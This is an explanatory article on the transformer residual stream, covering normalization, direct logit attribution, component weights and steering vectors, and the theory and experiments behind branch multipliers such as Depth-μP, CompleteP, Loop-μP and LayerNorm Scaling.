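# Weighting the residual stream in transformer models and its effect on output control

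## The residual stream and three ways to weight it

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Given some text, a transformer assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a single byte. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. For each token in the text, the network keeps a vector (a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B) and works largely by adding further vectors to it, layer after layer. This running sum is the **residual stream**, and its final value at the last token determines the probabilities for the next token.

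Any term of a sum can be multiplied by a weight, such as 2, 0.1 or 0. Designers do this before training, mostly to keep very deep models stable. Others do it to a trained model at inference, while the model runs, to change what it writes. Both groups call this "scaling", though the operations behave quite differently.

### How the sum comes about

The first term in the stream at each position is the embedding of the token there, a vector looked up in a table with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. Each layer that follows has two sublayers, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it scores how well the earlier tokens match, turns the scores into fractions that add up to one, and uses these as weights to average vectors computed from the earlier tokens. A layer runs many of these operations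 in parallel, each with its own matrices, and each is called an attention head. The MLP works on every position separately, multiplying the vector by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function, and multiplying the result by a second matrix.

Neither sublayer replaces the vector it reads. The model adds the sublayer's output to it, which is why these sublayers are **residual branches**; the route by which the old vector passes a branch unchanged is the **skip path**. A model with N layers has 2N branches. In the layout that most current models use, one layer does this:

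x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(Norm(x))

Norm stands for **normalization**, which rescales a vector to a standard size before the branch reads it. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ and adds a learned shift. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the shift:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / rms(x), where rms(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

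Here d is the length of the vector and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Implementations also add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) reports that RMSNorm has become the dominant choice, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the model families that use it.

Whether the stream is a plain sum depends on where the normalization is placed. The original 2017 transformer normalized the stream after every addition, x ← Norm(x + Attention(x)), so each later normalization rescaled what earlier branches had written. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compared this "post-norm" layout with the **pre-norm** layout shown above, which normalizes the stream only once, just before the prediction. A third option normalizes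 the branch's output just before the addition. Pre-norm is the canonical layout today, according to *Transforming Rank* (2026), and *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) lists GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA as examples.

For a pre-norm model, then, one can write the final stream at a token as

x = e + Σ (aₗ + mₗ)

with e the embedding, aₗ and mₗ the attention and MLP outputs of layer l, and the sum running over all layers. There is no approximation in this, though each term depends on the ones before it, since every branch computes its output from the stream as it then stands. Nothing shrinks the sum on the way up, and its length grows with depth, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) notes.

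The skip path is older than the transformer. Around 2014 engineers could train networks of 20 to 30 layers, but adding more layers made even the training error worse. In May 2015 Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the highway network, which carries each layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output, with learned gates that scale both. They took the idea from the LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory cell works by similar addition. That December Kaiming He and colleagues dropped the gates. Their ResNet gives the skip path a weight of exactly 1, and they later argued that this was crucial because modulating the skip path can make signals vanish. The 2017 transformer put a ResNet connection around every attention and feed-forward sublayer. Most later proposals for weighting keep the skip path at 1 and scale the sublayer's output instead.

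*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularized the name "residual stream". It proposed seeing the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output to it, and that output stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The paper also showed that an attention sublayer's output is a sum with one term per head, although code usually concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies once. Each head can therefore be treated as a separate term in the stream. From here on, a **component** is one head or one MLP. Elhage and colleagues worked mostly with toy models of at most two layers, without MLPs, and left normalization out of their main equations, so the additive picture is simpler there than in a working model.

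### From the stream to the next token

To get from the final stream to a prediction, the model normalizes it and compares the result with one vector for each vocabulary entry, the unembedding vector u(t). The dot product is the **logit** of token t, its score:

logit(t) = u(t) · Norm(x)

The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of these values over the vocabulary. The probabilities therefore depend only on differences between logits, and a difference of 1 (one "nat") means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

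Since x is a sum, one would like to say how much of a logit each component supplies. Normalization stands in the way, because rms(x) depends on all the components together. But on a given prompt, after the model has run, rms(x) is simply a number. Call it ρ. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*, used this to split the logits exactly. If zⱼ is the output of component j (counting the embedding as one more term), its **direct contribution** to the logit of t is

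gⱼ(t) = u(t) · (γ ⊙ zⱼ) / ρ

and the gⱼ(t) add up to logit(t). With LayerNorm the same thing works. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, which one can apply to each term separately, and the shift adds a constant. The usual name for the technique is "direct logit attribution"; *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) carries it further and splits each head's contribution by the token the head attended to.

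Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked the split on real models. Their prompts paired sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", and they measured the difference between the two labels' logits. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers of 32 heads, that difference is a sum of 1,189 terms: the embedding, 1,152 heads and 36 MLPs. The recorded contributions summed to the model's actual logit difference with a mean error of 0.045 nats, and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. The split is mathematically exact, so the error is presumably rounding from the models' 16-bit arithmetic. It is small, though not negligible next to an average difference of 0.68 nats.

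The split measures only a component's direct effect on the logits. A head may write something that has no bearing on any logit by itself but that a later MLP reads and turns into an answer. gⱼ misses this **indirect effect**. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that a later head can also cancel an earlier one's contribution, in which case the direct figure may have the wrong sign. Gao and Gao took twenty heads in Qwen3-4B and replaced their outputs with those from a second prompt, identical except that one of its example sentences belonged to the opposite class. This moved the answer by 1.08 nats. When they also kept the last six layers from reading the change, the shift fell to 0.39 nats. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same blocking did not reduce the shift. How much a direct contribution leaves out therefore depends on the model, and one cannot tell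 from the contribution itself.

### Three weights

A **branch multiplier** is part of the architecture. The layer becomes

x ← x + β · Attention(Norm(x))

and likewise for the MLP, where β is either a constant that the designer chose or a number that the model learns along with everything else. The ordinary transformer has β = 1. Training takes place with the multiplier already there, and can work around it: under β = 0.5 a branch may learn an output matrix twice as large and compute exactly what it would have computed without the multiplier. So β does not fix how much the branch contributes in the end. It does change the size of the contribution when training starts, and how far a given change in the branch's parameters moves the stream.

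A **component weight** w is applied to a trained model whose parameters stay fixed. A head or an MLP computes its output z, and the model adds w · z to the residual stream instead of z. A weight of 1 leaves the model unchanged, 0 deletes the component, and a negative weight reverses the sign of its output. Gao and Gao did this to three heads with weights of 2, 4 and 8. Chang and colleagues learned a weight for every component from a few labelled examples, but they applied the weights to the stored direct contributions, so the new logit is Σ wⱼ gⱼ(t). In their method, ρ keeps the value it had when all weights were 1 and later layers don't receive the reweighted output, whereas applying the weights in a running model would change both ρ and the inputs to later layers. Chang and colleagues note that removing a direct contribution leaves the others unchanged, while pruning a component alters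 the activations of the layers after it.

**Steering strength** multiplies something the model did not compute on this prompt. One takes a direction v, the **steering vector**, which somebody has found beforehand (often by comparing the stream on two kinds of prompt), and adds it:

x ← x + α · v

Gao and Gao added a direction at one and two times the size that the model itself uses, which they had measured from pairs of nearly identical prompts. Doubling a head's output has no effect on prompts where that output is zero, but the vector α · v is added regardless of the prompt. The number α means little on its own because the lengths of v and the stream can vary. The **relative strength**, which is the length of α · v divided by the length of the stream it is added to, can be compared across models and layers.

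### A two-token example

Consider a model with one layer, a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, whose unembedding vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). For one prompt, the embedding is (1, 1), the attention output is (3, 0) and the MLP output is (0, 2). The attention output favours A, the MLP output favours B and the embedding favours neither. The gain γ is 1, and the MLP output stays fixed throughout.

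The final stream is (4, 3). Its root mean square is √((16 + 9)/2), about 3.54, so the logits are 1.13 and 0.85 and the probability of A is 0.57. Now put a component weight on the attention output:

| Attention weight | Final stream | rms | p(A) | p(A) if rms stayed at 3.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 3) | 2.24 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 1 | (4, 3) | 3.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | (7, 3) | 5.39 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
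| 4 | (13, 3) | 9.43 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| without limit | grows | grows | approaches 0.80 | approaches 1 |

The last column gives the stored direct contribution multiplied by the weight, which is correct only at weight 1. Doubling the attention output makes the residual stream vector longer, so normalization divides every contribution by a larger number. Attention's contribution to the logit of A rises by 31 per cent, from 0.85 to 1.11, rather than doubling. The MLP's contribution to the logit of B falls from 0.57 to 0.37, even though the MLP was not reweighted.

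Steering with the direction (1, 0) and α = 3 also moves the stream from (4, 3) to (7, 3), which again gives p(A) = 0.68. The stream had length 5 before steering, so the relative strength is 3/5 = 0.6. On another prompt, where attention wrote (0, 0), the weight of 2 would have no effect, but steering would still add (3, 0).

Normalization makes every weight relative, so raising one part shrinks the rest. Elhage and colleagues described it as "a variable reweighting of the set of path terms". Doubling all the terms, including the embedding, would leave the logits unchanged. *READ* (2026), which concerns video models with the same kind of residual stream, concludes that a part that only lengthens or shortens the stream deserves no credit for the logit, even though the direct contribution gives it some. Conversely, the embedding in the example adds equally to both logits and so contributes nothing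 to the difference between them, but deleting it would raise p(A) from 0.57 to 0.60 because the stream would get shorter.

The ceiling at 0.80 matters less in a real model, which has far more room before a growing weight stops helping. RMSNorm with a gain of 1 gives every vector a length of √d, which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 64 in 4,096. The final RMSNorm also does not change which token is most likely, because it divides all the logits by the same positive number. A overtakes B once the attention weight passes two thirds, whether or not one recomputes ρ. The error in the last column would therefore be harmless in a program that always takes the most likely token, but not in one that samples from the probabilities.

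Normalization is a more serious problem further down in the network. McCormick writes in *Patterns and Messages*, a tutorial series on transformers, that normalization interrupts the additive picture but does not significantly break it. That seems fair when one is only dividing up the logits of a completed run. But each branch also normalizes its own input and then processes it nonlinearly. A real MLP would have read the stream just after attention, which is (4, 1) at weight 1 and (7, 1) at weight 2. After normalization, the second entry is 0.34 at weight 1 and 0.20 at weight 2, so a neuron that reads that entry loses two fifths of its input, even though the entry is 1 before normalization in both cases.

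## The mathematical case for scaling residual branches

The residual stream grows faster with depth when the branch outputs point in similar directions. The arguments for using a branch multiplier, and for choosing its value, start from this relationship.

### How fast the sum grows

Suppose that L branches each write a vector of length 1, and leave out the embedding. The squared length of their sum is the L squared lengths plus the dot products of all pairs. If the average cosine between two different outputs is c, then

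length = √(L + L(L − 1)c)

With c = 0 the length is √L, and with c = 1 it is L. In an untrained model c is close to 0, because the initial weights are random and random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. (In 4,096 dimensions a typical cosine is about 1/64.) For 64 branches the sum has these lengths:

| Branch multiplier | Uncorrelated outputs | Aligned outputs |
|---|---|---|
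| 1 | 8 | 64 |
| 1/√L = 1/8 | 1 | 8 |
| 1/L = 1/64 | 1/8 | 1 |

If the average cosine c between branches is positive, however small, the length of the unscaled sum grows in proportion to L once there are enough branches, as it does when the branches are fully aligned. With c = 0.1, the length is 21.6 for 64 branches and 82.4 for 256, so four times the branches give almost four times the length.

Even the slower growth makes the outputs of late branches small relative to the stream. After 64 uncorrelated outputs of length 1, the stream has length 8, so the next output of length 1 is one eighth as long as the stream. In *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) conclude that a layer needs an output of length about √L to overwrite what the stream holds. They expect training to produce such large outputs in deep layers,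 probably by raising the gain γ of the normalization in front of each branch, since regularization keeps the weight matrices small.

A multiplier shared by all branches doesn't remove this disadvantage by itself. With a multiplier of 1/8, the late branch adds a vector of length 1/8 to a stream of length 1, the same ratio as without the multiplier. The multiplier does shrink the branच outputs relative to the embedding. The stream e + β(z₁ + … + z_L) points in the same direction as e/β + z₁ + … + z_L, and normalization removes overall length, so giving every branch of a pre-norm model the multiplier 1/8 has the same effect as making the embedding eight times as large.

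Suppose the embedding and the outputs of all 64 branches have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. Without a multiplier, the first branch adds a vector as long as the residual stream, and the 64th adds one an eighth as long as the stream. Multiplying each branch's output by 1/√L, where L = 64 is the number of branches, changes these ratios to 0.125 and 0.089. The branches' relative contributions are then nearly equal, and each is small compared with the stream it is added to.

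Without normalization the stream grows much faster, because a branch that reads a longer stream also writes a longer output. *Loop-μP* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for a very wide linear network in which each branch is one random matrix: the stream's squared length grows as (1 + β²)^L. At β = 1 the squared length doubles with every branch, so after 64 branches the stream is about four billion times as long as the embedding. At β = 1/√L the squared length grows by a factor of (1 + 1/L)^L, which is always below e ≈ 2.72, so the stream stays below 1.65 times its original length.

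### Counting the paths

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derive the need for a multiplier from the number of routes that a signal can take through the network. With two branches F₁ and F₂ and an input z, the output is

z + βF₁(z) + βF₂(z + βF₁(z))

Here F₂ reads the input plus whatever F₁ has added. A Taylor expansion separates the two:

z + βF₁(z) + βF₂(z) + β²F₂′(z)F₁(z) + …

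F₂′(z), the matrix of derivatives of F₂ at z, describes how the output of F₂ responds to a small change in its input. The four terms correspond to the path that skips both branches, the two paths that go through a single branch, and the path that goes through both. The last term is the simplest form of an indirect effect.

The Residual Expansion Theorem extends this to L branches:

R(z) = z + β Σᵢ Fᵢ(z) + β² Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + O(β³)

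Dherin and Munn write λ for the multiplier and n for the depth. Their formula expresses an idea that Andreas Veit and colleagues published in 2016, that a residual network behaves like an ensemble of many shallower networks. As evidence, Veit and colleagues showed that removing a single block from a trained residual network reduced its accuracy only slightly, whereas removing a layer from a network without skip paths ruined it.

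The number of terms of order k is at least the number of ways to choose k branches out of L. With 64 branches, there are at least 64 terms of order one, 2,016 of order two, 41,664 of order three, and 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, over all orders. If β = 1, nothing counteracts this growth, which Dherin and Munn consider the reason deep networks have needed normalization. If β = 1/L, the terms of order k have a combined weight of at most 1/k! at any depth, so each sum over paths becomes something like an average.

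However, the size of the sum depends on the directions of the terms as well as their number. With β = 1/√L and 64 branches, the 2,016 second-order terms each have a weight of 1/64. If each term had length 1 before weighting, the weighted sum would have length 31.5 if they all pointed the same way, but only about 0.70 if they were uncorrelated. The theorem doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, so it isn't enough to choose between 1/L and 1/√L.

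Dherin and Munn tried both on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Their convolutional networks had two convolutions in each branch. For each setting, they tried ten learning rates with five random seeds each and reported the best average test accuracy, in per cent. A dash means the network did not train.

| Setting | 10 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, with batch normalization | 90.0 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
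| β = 1, no normalization | 85.2 | – | – |
| β = 1/n, no normalization | 87.9 | 87.5 | 81.5 |
| β = 1/√n, no normalization | 88.0 | 89.0 | 86.8 |

Either multiplier makes a 1,000-layer network trainable without normalization, but at that depth the final accuracy with 1/n is 5.3 points below that with 1/√n and 6.8 below that of the normalized network. (The 1,000-layer networks had half as many channels because of memory limits, so results are comparable only within a column.) Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n suppresses the longer paths too strongly, since a weight of 1/k! soon becomes tiny. In a separate experiment with 16 blocks and a single learning rate, test accuracy rose with the multiplier up to 1/√n, and training diverged at every larger value they tried. They recommend tuning the multiplier near 1/√n.

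### What changes once training starts

So far the case for 1/√L rests on branch outputs being uncorrelated, which is reasonable for random weights, but training tends to correlate them. All the branches write into the same stream, the loss depends on its final state, and the skip path carries the gradient of the loss back to every branch with little change. A training step therefore tends to push all the branch outputs in a similar direction, so the L small changes add up in proportion to L rather than √L.

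Suppose that one step shifts each branch's output by 0.1 before the multiplier, always in the same direction. The shift of the whole stream, as a fraction of the stream's length (with an embedding of length 1), is then:

| Branch multiplier | 64 branches | 256 branches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.60 |
| 1/√L | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| 1/L | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With a multiplier of 1/√L, the stream has the same length at both depths before training, but the same step moves it twice as far in the deeper model. At 256 branches, a single step would shift the stream by more than its own length. The designer can fix this either by keeping 1/√L and lowering the learning rate by a factor of √L, or by changing the multiplier to 1/L and leaving the learning rate alone.

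### Depth-μP and CompleteP

These two repairs correspond to two published recipes, both from a line of work called μP ("maximal update parametrization"), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu began with rules for making networks wider. The practical aim is to avoid tuning large models by finding the best learning rate on a small model, where trial runs take less compute, and using a formula to convert it into the right setting for a large one. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states two requirements behind such formulas. First, the typical size of the stream's entries, and of the change one training step makes to them, should not depend on the model's width or depth. Second, subject to the first, every weight matrix's update should contribute as much as possible.

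Depth-μP, which Greg Yang and others proposed in 2024, uses β = 1/√L. With the Adam optimizer, it also multiplies the learning rate inside the branches by 1/√L. CompleteP, which Nolan Dey and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses β = 1/L and a learning rate that doesn't change with depth. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of weight matrices in a branch.

A branch with a single matrix computes βWx, and we assume that ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, is about 1 at initialization. By the argument for uncorrelated outputs, a stable start requires β‖W‖ to be at most about 1/√L. After a training step, the branch computes β(W + ΔW)x. The changes from different branches add up without canceling, so each can be only about 1/L in size, which means β‖ΔW‖ ≈ 1/L. Both recipes meet these conditions. With β = 1/√L the weights change by about 1/√L per step, and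 with β = 1/L they change by about 1.

Now give the branch two matrices, as in βW₂W₁x. After a step it computes

β(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁)x = β(W₂W₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁)x

The last product comes from changing both matrices at once and has no counterpart in the single-matrix case. If it too is to contribute as much as it can, then β‖ΔW₂‖‖ΔW₁‖ must be about 1/L, just like β‖ΔW₂‖‖W₁‖ and β‖W₂‖‖ΔW₁‖. Multiplying the last two conditions and dividing by the first gives β‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ ≈ 1/L. With initial matrices of size about 1, that leaves only β = 1/L. The following table gives orders of magnitude, summed over all L branches where it says "total":

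| Two matrices per branch | β = 1/√L | β = 1/L |
|---|---|---|
| Total branch output at initialization | 1 | 1/√L |
| Change in each matrix per step | 1/√L | 1 |
| Total effect of changing one matrix | 1 | 1 |
| Total effect of changing both at once | 1/√L | 1 |

With 64 branches and β = 1/√L, the joint effect is an eighth of what it could be, and it keeps shrinking as depth increases. The change within each branch also shrinks. W₁ produces the inputs to an MLP's neurons, so if it changes by only 1/√L per step, the neurons of a very deep model change little. A third or fourth matrix adds more products of this kind but no new condition. Attention sublayers and MLPs each contain at least two matrices, so Zheng and colleagues conclude that 1/L suits transformers better.

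A 1/√L multiplier can still be stable under this argument. With a suitably lowered learning rate, a two-matrix branch that uses this multiplier meets every condition on the size of the stream. It fails only the requirement that each kind of update be as large as possible. Whether meeting that requirement affects model quality is an empirical question.

Zheng and colleagues compared the 1/L and 1/√L recipes by training GPT-2-style models on 300 million tokens of web text each. Their base model had depth 4 and width 256, and they scaled up to depth 256 and width 4,096. If a recipe works, the best base learning rate for the small model is also best for the larger ones. The best rate stayed nearly the same under 1/L, but under 1/√L it shifted as depth increased with all four optimizers they tried. When they added another linear layer at the end of every attention sublayer and MLP, the best rate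 again held steady under 1/L but rose under 1/√L, which means that the 1/√L recipe had set the learning rate of deep models too low.

The comparison with unscaled models is less clear-cut. With the paper's main optimizer, a variant of Muon, the best learning rate stayed fairly steady across depths even at β = 1, although the deeper models had a higher loss than with 1/L. When Zheng and colleagues removed the LayerNorm layers, unscaled training became unstable and the best learning rate no longer transferred across depths, while the 1/L models still trained at depth 256. Normalization evidently provides some of the same stability as the multiplier at ordinary depths. With another optimizer, Sophia, the unscaled models reached a lower loss than the 1/L models when each used its own best learning rate.

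Other evidence favours an exponent of 1/2, or neither exponent. Wang and colleagues interpret the earlier experiments as showing that the learning rate transfers across depths with any exponent between 1/2 and 1, and they cite two settings in which 1/√L gave a slightly lower loss. In their own runs with 1/√L, the same base learning rate was best for models with 12, 24 and 48 distinct layers. This appears to contradict the test by Zheng and colleagues, but the range of depths may explain much of the difference. The joint effect in the table falls only by half between 12 and 48 layers, whereas it falls to an eighth between depths 4 and 256. The optimizers and the amounts of training data also differed. *OneTrans-V2* (ByteDance Global E-Commerce Recommendation Foundation Team, 2026) describes a deployed recommender system that uses the 1/√L rule. Its N transformer blocks have a multiplier of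 1/√(2N), which equals 1/√L because each block has two branches.

The result of comparing branch multipliers can depend on the learning rate used with each one. Plain gradient descent changes weights in proportion to their gradient, and a branch multiplier β shrinks the gradient inside the branch by that factor. At β = 1/√L, this produces the smaller weight changes that Depth-μP requires. At β = 1/L, the changes are too small unless the learning rate grows in proportion to L. Adam, Muon and most other modern optimizers rescale the gradient before updating the weights, which cancels the factor β.

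Dherin and Munn used gradient descent with momentum and searched learning rates up to 0.5. At β = 1/n, the best rate for 1,000 layers should be about a hundred times the best rate for 10, so it may have exceeded 0.5. Some of the accuracy they lost at 1/n could therefore be due to the learning rate rather than the suppression of long paths. Their experiment also had a different aim, which was to find the best accuracy after tuning at each depth. Zheng and colleagues note that their own theory does not guarantee the lowest loss when one tunes every model separately.

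### Models that reuse their layers

Looped transformers run the same stack of layers several times before predicting a token, which adds depth without adding parameters. Wang and colleagues show that looping differs from ordinary extra depth because repeated layers write correlated outputs from the start.

Their simplest case is again a linear network with one random matrix W per branch. If R branches have different matrices, the first-order part of the stream is β(W₁ + … + W_R)e. Its R terms are uncorrelated, so its length is β√R. If one matrix runs R times, the same vector βWe is added R times, and the length is βR. The multiplier β must therefore fall at least as fast as 1/R to keep the stream from growing with R. Training leads to the same exponent, because a change to W affects every pass and the effects add up. If the multiplier fell faster than 1/R, the updates would shrink as R grows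 unless the learning rate rose with R, and in their analysis a rising rate makes training unstable. Only a 1/R multiplier with a constant learning rate is both stable and able to learn.

For a stack of L branches run R times, the recipe that Wang and colleagues call Loop-μP combines this with Depth-μP and sets the multiplier in proportion to 1/(R√L). Suppose eight branches run eight times, with outputs of length 1. One pass adds about √8 ≈ 2.8. If the eight passes are fully aligned, they add up to 22.6, compared with 8 for 64 separate branches. Treating the loops as extra depth would give a multiplier of 1/8, which reduces the 22.6 to 2.8, but the sum would still grow with the number of loops. The Loop-μP multiplier, 0.044, reduces it to 1.

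Real transformers follow this pattern. Wang and colleagues ran an untrained 12-layer stack up to 64 times, and without a multiplier the residual stream's norm grew in proportion to the number of passes. When they chained separate 12-layer stacks, it grew as the square root of the number of stacks. They also trained 12-layer models on 10 billion tokens each with one, two, four and eight loops. With a loop factor of 1/R, where R is the number of loops, the best learning rate was 0.00125 at every loop count. Without the loop factor, the best rate fell to 0.00075 at eight loops, and training diverged at rates of 0.003 or more with four or eight loops. With the steeper factor R^(−3/2), the best rate rose to 0.003 at eight loops. The 1/R factor also gave the lowest loss at every loop count above one.

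### What the derivations assume

Zheng and colleagues derive their result for a linear network without attention or normalization, trained for one step on one example, as width and depth go to infinity. Under further assumptions, they extend it to nonlinear networks, several steps and several examples. Wang and colleagues prove their classification for linear networks under plain gradient descent, and give a heuristic argument for nonlinear networks and for Adam. Dherin and Munn allow nonlinear branches, but they rely on a Taylor series whose first few terms give a good approximation only when β is small enough for the network's depth. They do not test transformers, but name them as a next step.

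All the arguments for 1/L also assume that the changes in different branches add up instead of partly cancelling. This is hard to check in a trained model. After training a 48-layer model without loops, Wang and colleagues found that the outputs of different layers had low similarity overall and resembled mainly those of nearby layers. Low similarity does not establish that the branches are uncorrelated. By the formula for the length of a sum, an average cosine of just 1/(L − 1), or 0.016 for 64 branches, doubles the squared length compared with the uncorrelated case, so aligned changes large enough to matter could be almost invisible in any single pair of layers.

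Training can compensate for a multiplier by adjusting the weights, so none of these theories predicts which layers will write the largest vectors. They concern trainability and don't directly address control of a finished model. After training, one can multiply β into the branch's output matrix (and its bias, if it has one) and delete it from the code without changing the model's predictions. Doubling a head's output then doubles a contribution that already includes β, and how far the logits move depends on the model's learned weights.

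## Training experiments with fixed branch multipliers

Engineers shrank residual branches before anyone had worked out how much to shrink them. In 2016 Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google found that very wide versions of their image classifier Inception-ResNet "died" early in training, when the last layer before the classifier produced only zeros. Lowering the learning rate didn't help, but multiplying each branch's output by a constant between 0.1 and 0.3 did. GPT-2 and Fixup (both 2019), SkipInit and ReZero (both 2020), LayerScale (2021) and DeepNorm (2022) each used a different version of this idea. Below, F(x) is a branch's output, L is the number of branches, N is the number of layers and m is the number of weight matrices in a branch.

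| Rule | Formula | What it scales | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet | x + βF(x), β from 0.1 to 0.3 | Branch | Very wide networks no longer died |
| GPT-2 | Residual weights start at 1/√L of their usual size | Initial weights only | No separate test |
| Fixup | A branch's last matrix starts at 0, the others at L^(−1/(2m−2)) of their usual size | Initial weights, plus a learned branch multiplier that starts at 1 | Stable training at 10,000 layers without normalization |
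| SkipInit | x + αF(x), α learned from 0 or a small constant | Branch | 1,000-layer image networks trained without normalization |
| ReZero | x + αF(x), α learned from 0 | Branch | 12-layer transformers converged 56% faster |
| LayerScale | x + λ ⊙ F(x), each entry of λ learned from a value between 0.1 and 10⁻⁶ | Branch, one number per channel | 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet without extra data |
| DeepNorm | Norm(αx + F(x)), α = (2N)^(1/4), with some initial weights multiplied by (8N)^(−1/4) | Skip path and initial weights | 1,000-layer transformers trained stably |

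A branch whose multiplier α starts at zero can still learn. The weights inside F receive no gradient at first, because their gradient is multiplied by α, but α usually does receive one. The first training step makes α nonzero, and the branch's weights start to change after that. Before that first step, the stream passes through every layer unchanged.

DeepNorm is the only rule here that scales the skip path. It uses the post-norm layout. Because normalization removes overall length, Norm(αx + F(x)) equals Norm(x + F(x)/α). For 100 layers α is 3.8, so scaling the skip path by α is equivalent to using a branch multiplier of 0.27.

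### The curse of depth

All of these rules start every branch of a network at about the same scale. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) found that the later layers of many language models do surprisingly little, so they proposed a rule that depends on the layer's position.

The first test was to delete one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models, without retraining, and measure accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Deleting an early layer severely reduced accuracy. Deleting a layer after about the 18th often made almost no difference, and sometimes raised accuracy. The second test measured the angle between the residual stream vectors at different layers, as a fraction of 180 degrees. In DeepSeek-7B this fraction fell below 0.2 (36 degrees) after the 18th layer, and in LLaMA2-13B it approached zero over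 the last third of the network.

BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, showed the opposite pattern: removing early layers did little harm, while removing late ones hurt performance. To rule out other differences between the models, Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where normalization was applied, and found the same contrast. In the pre-norm model, removing almost any layer after the first barely changed accuracy on ARC-easy, a set of school science questions. This last result is weaker than it looks, because the small model had little accuracy to lose. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) reports 35.0 per cent on ARC-easy for a pre-norm model of about this size, and guessing among four answers gives 25 per cent.

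*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared pre-norm models that had between 12 and 32 layers but the same width and training settings. The variance of the residual stream at the last layer increased with depth, and the individual layers of deeper models were less useful and more redundant.

Sun and colleagues blame pre-norm. As the stream grows, the normalization in front of each branch divides by a larger number, so the branch responds less to any given change in the stream. The derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input is the identity matrix plus a term of order 1/σ, where σ² is the variance of the stream. When σ is large, the layer is close to doing nothing. Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the output of each normalization in layer l by a fixed number:

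Norm(x) → Norm(x)/√l

They describe the variance of an ordinary pre-norm model as growing exponentially with depth, but their lemma only shows that the growth is between linear and exponential. The recursion behind the lemma gives a more specific rate. With its constants set to 1, each layer multiplies σ² by 1 + 1/σ, which adds σ to the variance. So σ rises by about one half per layer, and the variance grows as the square of depth, as it does for aligned branch outputs. With the 1/√l factor, each layer adds only σ/√l, and the variance grows linearly.

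The rule scales a branch's input rather than its output, so it is not quite a branch multiplier. In a simple MLP with ReLU neurons and no biases, the output is still scaled by exactly 1/√l. In attention, the scores between tokens are scaled by 1/l, because both vectors in each dot product shrink, so a head starts out spreading its attention more evenly. Training can also undo the factor by raising the gain γ. Ordinary training tends to raise gains with depth anyway. Srivastava and Kanan found that the gains in front of the MLPs of LLaMA-2 7B rise this way, as Franke and colleagues would expect.

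### Does the 1/√l rule help?

Sun and colleagues report that the rule gives a lower loss than existing normalization and scaling methods in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, and that the advantage persists after fine-tuning. They also find that the rule works less well with GPT-2's scaled initialization, which they recommend dropping. *IMU-1* (2026), a training recipe for small language models, adopted the rule.

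In an independent test, Srivastava and Kanan trained each model on 80 tokens per parameter and tuned the learning rate separately for each method, except at 1.3 billion parameters, where they extrapolated it from smaller models. The table gives the average accuracy over seven tasks, in per cent, and the perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better.

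| Parameters | Accuracy, pre-norm | Accuracy, 1/√l | Perplexity, pre-norm | Perplexity, 1/√l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134 million | 40.8 | 41.3 | 110.5 | 93.8 |
| 554 million | 46.0 | 45.6 | 34.7 | 26.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 48.0 | 50.9 | 21.0 | 16.7 |

The one drop in average accuracy comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions; the average over the other six tasks rises. At 1.3 billion parameters, normalizing each branch's output as well as its input did slightly better than the rule, with an accuracy of 51.6 and a perplexity of 15.7.

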